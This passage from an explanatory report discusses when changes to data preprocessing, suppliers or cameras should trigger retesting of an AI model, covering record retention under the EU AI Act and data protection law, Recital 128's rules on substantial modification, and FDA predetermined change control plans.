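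Storage periods can conflict too. The AI Act will require providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, while EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. A provider can usually keep the record and delete the images, but then nobody can repeat the recorded steps. It should therefore have someone independent repeat them and sign the result before it deletes the images.

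### Which changes should trigger a retest

A small change to preprocessing can alter the model as much as a change to the training method. The response to a preprocessing change should depend on whether it alters the data that reach the model, and for which subgroups.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New settings, order or fitted constants | Count again, retrain, and repeat the safety test on new cases |
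| Software update that should change nothing | Run saved reference inputs through both versions, and retest if the outputs differ by more than the stated tolerance |
| New data through the same step | Compare the share removed or altered in each subgroup, and retest if any share leaves its limits |
| A hospital or supplier changes its de-identification | Treat it as a new step, even if the files look the same |
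| New camera or scanner in the deployed system | Test the finished model on the new inputs, then compare models with and without each step that the sharper or different images could affect |
| Wider operating conditions or a stricter safety requirement | Check the counts for the new conditions, and test the model in them |
| Correction to the record only | No retest, unless it shows that an earlier test used the wrong version |

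Developers can easily overlook a supplier's changes because their own code stays the same. The contract with a hospital or other data supplier should require notice of any change to filtering or de-identification, along with new counts. A change to one step can also affect later ones. For example, brightening night frames may help the face detector find more faces, so the unchanged blurring step alters more pedestrians.

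The law uses a different threshold: Recital 128 of the AI Act, which DATUREX reproduces, treats a system as new if its intended purpose changes or if another change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, may affect its compliance. The provider must then have the system reassessed. Changes that come from a system's continued learning after release are exempt if the provider planned them and had them assessed in advance. It isn't clear whether retraining a model on differently filtered data would make it a new system. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this question in June 2026.

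US rules already let manufacturers plan such changes in advance. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan to retrain a model every year on new scans could include the preprocessing steps, the minimum count for each subgroup and the non-inferiority margin.

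Whatever the law requires, each new release should list which preprocessing entries still apply, which have changed and which no longer apply. It should also state which test results come from an earlier version, since a result for last year's blurring software may not hold for this year's.
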